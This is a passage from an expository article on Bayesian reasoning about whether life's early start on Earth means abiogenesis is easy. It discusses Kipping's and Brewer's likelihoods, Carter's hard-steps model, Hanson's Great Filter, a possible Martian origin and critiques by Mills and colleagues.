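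Whitmire does not go this far and applies the rule to life's existence but not to its date. The rest of the argument is that chemistry determines how long life takes to begin, while the Sun determines how long a planet stays habitable, so there is no reason for the two times to be similar, and one should be much longer than the other. To check this kind of reasoning, Whitmire notes that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year.

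This supports Kipping's assumption that λ is probably extreme, but does not show which extreme is right. The 2022 paper nevertheless used it to justify a prior close to 1 for easy life, and concluded that life on Earth-like planets is not rare. The 2025 paper withdraws that step as a mistake. It instead gives easy and hard abiogenesis equal prior probabilities, and finds a probability above 91% that abiogenesis is easy.

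Even researchers who accept the rule can draw a much weaker conclusion from it. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, adopt Whitmire's reasoning but apply it to the whole observable universe. If the expected number of civilisations there is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). This is below 5% when n is below 0.051, so they reject lower values at 95% confidence. The corresponding lower limit for our galaxy is 8 × 10⁻¹³, or roughly one civilisation per trillion galaxies, which is fully compatible with humans being alone. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is disputed.

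The two results differ because they use different descriptions of the evidence. One is that life arose on a particular planet chosen in advance, and the other is that it arose on at least one of a great many planets. A low λ makes only the first very improbable. The second fits our situation better, because nobody picked out Earth before it had life.

Brewer and colleagues build this description into a full likelihood. For N habitable planets it is proportional to

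(1 − e^(−NλT)) × λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

The part after the multiplication sign is their simplified version of Kipping's likelihood, which also contains Brewer's from 2008. The new factor in front is the chance that life begins anywhere. It stays close to 1 until λ falls to about 1/(NT) and then drops towards zero, so our existence does supply the lower limit that the log-uniform prior lacked.

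With 10²² habitable planets, about one for every two stars in the observable universe, that limit is around 2 × 10⁻²³ per Gyr. This is lower than the limit in the last row of the table, where the chance that λ is below 1 was still 38%. A universe that extends far beyond what we can observe would lower the limit further. Brewer and colleagues therefore find that pessimistic rates remain possible. Their derivation assumes that every inhabited planet produces the same number of observers regardless of when its life began, which they concede may be unrealistic.

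### Why a second origin would tell us more

Observers must find life on their own planet, but not on others. Spiegel and Turner consider the case in which life also began independently on Mars within 0.5 Gyr of the planet becoming habitable. The likelihood for Earth is then multiplied by 1 − e^(−0.5λ), where λ is the rate at which life begins. Unlike the likelihood for Earth, this factor is not divided by the probability that life begins early enough for observers to evolve. If λ is one-millionth per Gyr, the factor is one in two million.

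In the optimistic case, the chance that λ is below 1 per Gyr falls to about 1%. This figure is about the same whether the prior's lower limit is 10⁻³, 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻²², because the lowest rates no longer fit the evidence. A second origin of life on Earth, or one on a planet around another star, would have a similar effect.

The calculation requires that the two planets share the same λ and that neither seeded the other. Martian organisms related to those on Earth would be evidence that life began once and then travelled between the planets. If life started on Mars and travelled here, the early date would be slightly weaker evidence that life begins easily, because Mars may have had oceans by 4.50 Gya, giving life longer to begin. Kipping calculates that the Bayes factor would fall from 13 to 9.

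Life around another star would be much less likely to share our ancestry. Kipping estimates that objects from other planetary systems strike Earth only about once every 200 million years, so nearly all of them would have to carry living organisms for one to have seeded Earth before LUCA lived.

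## Why life might look early even if it rarely begins: hard steps and the Great Filter

Kipping's calculation allows for one slow process between the first life and the first observers. If evolution had to pass through several slow processes, an early start would be less surprising, even if life almost never begins. This idea comes from Carter's 1983 paper, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*.

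### Carter's coincidence

Evolution took about 4 Gyr to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun burns steadily for about 10 Gyr. These times differ by a factor of only about 2.5, although their causes are unrelated. The time evolution took depends on the complexity of living things, while the Sun's lifetime depends on the weakness of gravity.

Carter compares the Sun's lifetime with the average time evolution would take to produce a civilisation on a planet like Earth. If the two were about the same, that would be an unlikely coincidence. If the average were much shorter, humans should have appeared when the Sun was young, and Carter can think of no reason for the delay. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would usually take a large part of their star's lifetime, as Earth has. Carter therefore prefers the last option and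 concludes that civilisations are extremely rare.

Carter supposes that evolution must complete n critical steps, now usually called hard steps, each with an average wait longer than the time available. The chance of completing one of them by a given time is roughly proportional to that time, so the chance of completing all n is roughly proportional to the nth power of that time. With ten hard steps, half of all successes come in the last 7% of the time available. The more hard steps there are, the closer to the end of that time observers should appear.

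Carter thought Earth might stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, which implied only one or two hard steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the final advance in the brain. He had expected dozens, so he wondered whether Earth might become uninhabitable long before the Sun burned out, as later climate models predicted it would.

### Why hard steps all take about the same time

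Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, describes a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the burglar almost always fails. When the burglar does succeed, the two easy locks take about their usual time. The other three take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with 0.24 hours left at the end. The last two locks therefore take equally long on average in successful attempts, even though the last is ten times harder.

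As in Kipping's triangle, which is the case of two hard steps, this happens because every set of waiting times that fits into the window is equally likely. Making a step harder means fewer planets complete all n steps, but does not change the timing on those that do. On those planets, the completion times are spread like n random points in a window of length T, so the gaps between them, including those at the beginning and end, average T/(n + 1).

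Suppose abiogenesis is one of the n steps. It must be the earliest, because the others require life. Each random point falls after time t with probability 1 − t/T, so the chance that at least one falls before t is

1 − (1 − t/T)^n

The table applies this to t = 0.2 Gyr and T = 5.3 Gyr. If abiogenesis is easy, life almost certainly begins within t, so the Bayes factor in favour of easy abiogenesis is 1 divided by the chance in the third column.

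| Hard steps, including abiogenesis (n) | Average gap (Gyr) | Chance of life within 0.2 Gyr | Bayes factor for easy abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 4% | 26.5 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 7% | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 14% | 7.0 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 21% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 32% | 3.1 |

Kipping also uses the date at which observers appeared. With that date included, the evidence favors easy abiogenesis by a factor of 13 if there were two hard steps, 6.8 if there were four and 4.8 if there were six. Someone who began undecided would be 87% confident that abiogenesis is easy if there were four hard steps, or 83% if there were six, instead of Kipping's 93%.

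The effect is greater for later dates of first life. If we accept only the Australian microfossils, t is 0.94 Gyr, close to the average gap for four hard steps. The chance of life by then is 54% even if abiogenesis is hard, so the early start is barely evidence that life begins easily.

### The time that Earth has left

In 2003 the physicist Victor Flambaum used similar reasoning against the lottery argument. He proposed that about ten crucial steps separate the first organisms from humans, so life had to begin early to leave time for them. In *On the Nonobservability of Recent Biogenesis* (2003), Lineweaver and Davis agreed that life could not have begun recently but replied that "nonrecent" does not mean "rapid". They repeated their earlier argument that if life had begun later, observers could have evolved later too.

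Lineweaver and Davis supported this reply by comparing the time Earth has left with the time abiogenesis took. Hanson's result implies that the two should have the same average length if abiogenesis is hard. Lineweaver and Davis estimated 2 Gyr for the time left and 0.1 Gyr for abiogenesis, a ratio of 20. They concluded that abiogenesis was probably one of the easier steps.

However, random gaps with the same average can differ widely. If we join the first and last gaps into one stretch of time, the boundary between them is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The last gap therefore has a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of being at least 20 times as long as the first, however many hard steps there are. A ratio that high would be good evidence for easy abiogenesis, but the actual ratio is uncertain. With the LUCA date and 0.9 Gyr left, the chance is 18%, and with 1.8 Gyr left it is 10%. Lineweaver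 and Davis acknowledge that their ratio could be as low as 2, which would make the chance one in three, and they call the evidence marginal.

The time Earth has left is a stronger objection to Flambaum's ten steps. With ten hard steps in a window of 5.3 Gyr, the chance of having at least 0.9 Gyr left is 16%. If the window is 6.2 Gyr, the chance of having at least 1.8 Gyr left is only 3%. A typical wait of 0.2 Gyr would require about 25 hard steps, and the chance of having even 0.9 Gyr left would then be about 1%. So the more hard steps we add to account for life's early start, the more surprising it is that Earth has so much time left.

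### A head start on Mars

In *Does Life's Rapid Appearance Imply a Martian Origin?* (2003), the physicist Paul Davies argued that the same mismatch may instead mean that life began on Mars. He reasoned that if abiogenesis is hard, it probably happened wherever it had the most time. He assumed that life existed on Earth by 3.9 billion years ago and had only 100 million years to begin here, but that Mars had been suitable since 4.5 billion years ago, 600 million years earlier. Rocks thrown up by impacts could then have carried life to Earth.

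If abiogenesis is a single hard step, life is about six times as likely to have begun on Mars as on Earth. Each further hard step within abiogenesis multiplies those odds by another six, so with two steps a Martian origin is about 97% probable. A wait of 0.6 billion years also fits better with Earth having about 1 billion years left.

Newer dates remove most of this advantage. If Mars had oceans from 4.50 Gya and life existed on Earth by 4.2 Gya, life had at most 0.3 Gyr to begin on Mars, compared with 0.2 Gyr on Earth. Davies's factor of six then falls to about 1.5 per step.

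A Martian origin also does little to weaken the evidence against hard abiogenesis. Kipping's Bayes factor for this scenario is 9. It rises to 10.5 if Earth's biosphere has 1.8 billion years left, and it would fall to about 5 with four hard steps instead of two.

### How many hard steps were there?

Estimates of n, the number of hard steps, depend heavily on Earth's future. If 0.9 Gyr of a 5.3-Gyr window is left, and we treat that as an average gap, n is about 5. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, assumed that complex life has about another 1 Gyr, and gave a best guess of four hard steps and a limit of fewer than ten. If 1.8 Gyr is left, as some newer models predict, the average-gap method gives two or three. The Bayes factor for easy abiogenesis is then about 15 with two hard steps and 10 with three, so a longer future for the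 biosphere restores much of the evidence that is lost when n is higher.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, instead fix the number of steps and estimate how long each takes. Their fullest model has four steps: abiogenesis, eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus), sexual reproduction and intelligence. For the average wait at each step, they use a log-uniform prior that runs from roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁰ Gyr. They then compare these waits with Earth's record, taking into account that observers exist only where all four steps succeed in time.

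Their prior, which doesn't take the dates into account, gives an 18% probability that intelligent life arises on more than 1% of planets like Earth. In one version, with life by 3.8 Gya, eukaryotes by 1.8 Gya and sex by 1.2 Gya, the dates lower this to 0.03% and raise the probability that intelligent life arises on fewer than one such planet in 10²⁴ from 29% to 89%.

The dates count against very fast steps, since a transition that took 1 Gyr is unlikely to have an average wait of 0.1 Gyr. They do not distinguish between long waits and extremely long ones, so how rare intelligence appears depends on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider priors with a lower maximum for the average wait unrealistic. In their three-step model, that maximum would have to drop to about 40 Gyr for even 10% of the posterior probability to lie on a better than one in ten chance of intelligent life.

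Their conclusion that intelligence is rare does not depend on abiogenesis being hard. It holds even when they allow abiogenesis to have taken anything from no time to 900 Myr, although the dates then fit both common and rare life. To rule out extremely rare abiogenesis, they would need evidence that life began within 5 Myr of Earth becoming habitable, or evidence of a second independent origin.

Red dwarfs, which are small stars, can last for a trillion years. Under the model, a planet whose window is 200 times as long as Earth's is about 40,000 times as likely to complete two hard steps. Observers should then usually find themselves near red dwarfs, unless planets there are much less suitable for life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that these planets are less suitable by a factor of more than 10,000.

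Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, model catastrophes that can undo a completed hard step. In their model, hard steps can happen quickly or in clusters, so researchers may have underestimated the number of hard steps, n. A quick origin of life would then be weaker evidence that abiogenesis was easy.

### Whether hard steps exist

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the delay that puzzled Carter may have occurred because Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the forms of life that led to them. Each new form could evolve only once the environment allowed it, and changes such as the build-up of oxygen took billions of years. Human-like life could therefore be likely to evolve and still arrive late.

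Researchers often consider a step hard because it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. But each might have arisen other times in lineages that died out without trace, or the first success might have prevented others by occupying the available niches or changing the environment.

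One example is an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, whose ancestors acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago. A separate, much older acquisition gave rise to algae and land plants. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these had lived and died out more than 500 million years ago, we probably couldn't tell that such an acquisition had happened twice. Similarly, life may have begun several times, with only one line surviving.

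Mills and colleagues accept that the spacing of the five candidates seems to support the hard-steps model, and they do not claim to have refuted it. The gaps average 0.84 Gyr, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 Gyr. They are more regular than the model predicts, since Hanson calculates that the standard deviation should be at least 76% of the average, or about 0.64 Gyr here. With so few gaps, the difference may be due to chance. It may also reflect how researchers choose candidates, because Hanson looked for evenly spaced innovations in the fossil record.

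Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation, in which the last transitions became possible only after oxygen levels rose. They still found a posterior probability of more than 60% that the transition rates give intelligent life a chance below one in 10¹². That result also depends on a prior that allows extremely long waits, so it does not show that Mills and colleagues are wrong.

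Even if observers appeared late because the environment changed slowly, life's early start might not regain its full strength as evidence. Living things produced the oxygen, so a later origin of life might have delayed everything that followed. If the path from first life to observers always takes 4.2 Gyr, life must begin within the first 1.1 Gyr of the window for observers to appear before it closes, and the Bayes factor for easy abiogenesis is only between 5 and 6.

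### What easy life would mean for the Great Filter

Hanson studied hard steps to explain why the universe looks lifeless. He expects some advanced civilisations would spread from star to star and visibly change the places they colonised. Astronomers see no sign of this among roughly 10²² stars, so something must make dead matter extremely unlikely to give rise to such a civilisation. Hanson calls this the Great Filter. It could include the need for the right kind of planet, the origin of life, any later step in evolution, or a disaster that usually destroys civilisations before they spread.

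If abiogenesis is easy, the other steps must account for more of the filter. In one illustration, Hanson divides the filter among eleven steps: nine in biology, one for the right planet and star, and one for surviving the near future. On average, each step must then reduce the chance of success by a factor of 100. Without abiogenesis, the average for the remaining ten rises to about 160. If the steps share the filter equally in both cases, humanity's chance of surviving the near future falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

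Hanson therefore regards evidence that life evolved easily as bad news. Independent life on Mars would be worse news than an early start on Earth, because it would be stronger evidence that life begins easily. But neither would show whether the filter lies in a later step in our past or in our future.

The late arrival of observers on Earth gives some reason to think the Great Filter is in our past. Starting from even odds, Kipping finds odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely evolves. The shift is small because intelligence could also be fairly common but slow to evolve. If it took 5 Gyr on average, nearly two-thirds of planets like Earth would produce it in time, and that average would fit our arrival date about 70% as well as an extremely long one.

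The table shows how these odds could affect a person's view of the future. It assumes that one step accounts for most of the filter and that the person starts out giving equal probability to three possibilities. The third column applies Kipping's Bayes factor of 13 for easy abiogenesis. The last column also treats the 3 to 2 odds as a Bayes factor for a hard step between first life and humans.

| Where most of the filter lies | Before the evidence | After life's early start | After our late arrival too |
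|---|---|---|---|
| Abiogenesis | 33% | 4% | 3% |
| Between first life and humans | 33% | 48% | 58% |
| In our future | 33% | 48% | 39% |

Life's early start raises the probability of a filter ahead from 33% to 48%, and our late arrival then lowers it to 39%. With a Bayes factor of 5 instead of 13, the final probability is 37%. These percentages depend on the equal starting probabilities. Also, odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare do not show that it is rare enough to explain why we see no other civilizations.

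Mills and colleagues' argument makes a past filter less likely. If human-like life is likely to evolve on planets like Earth, then by Hanson's reasoning the filter is mainly either a shortage of such planets or something still ahead of us. Mills and colleagues question whether there is anything to explain, since astronomers have searched for only a small part of the possible signals. This is a weaker reply to Hanson, because his evidence is the absence of visible colonisation. But Hanson accepts that travel between stars may be much harder than it looks. If it is practically impossible, civilisations could be common and long-lived without spreading, and an easy origin of life would be no reason to fear for our own survival.
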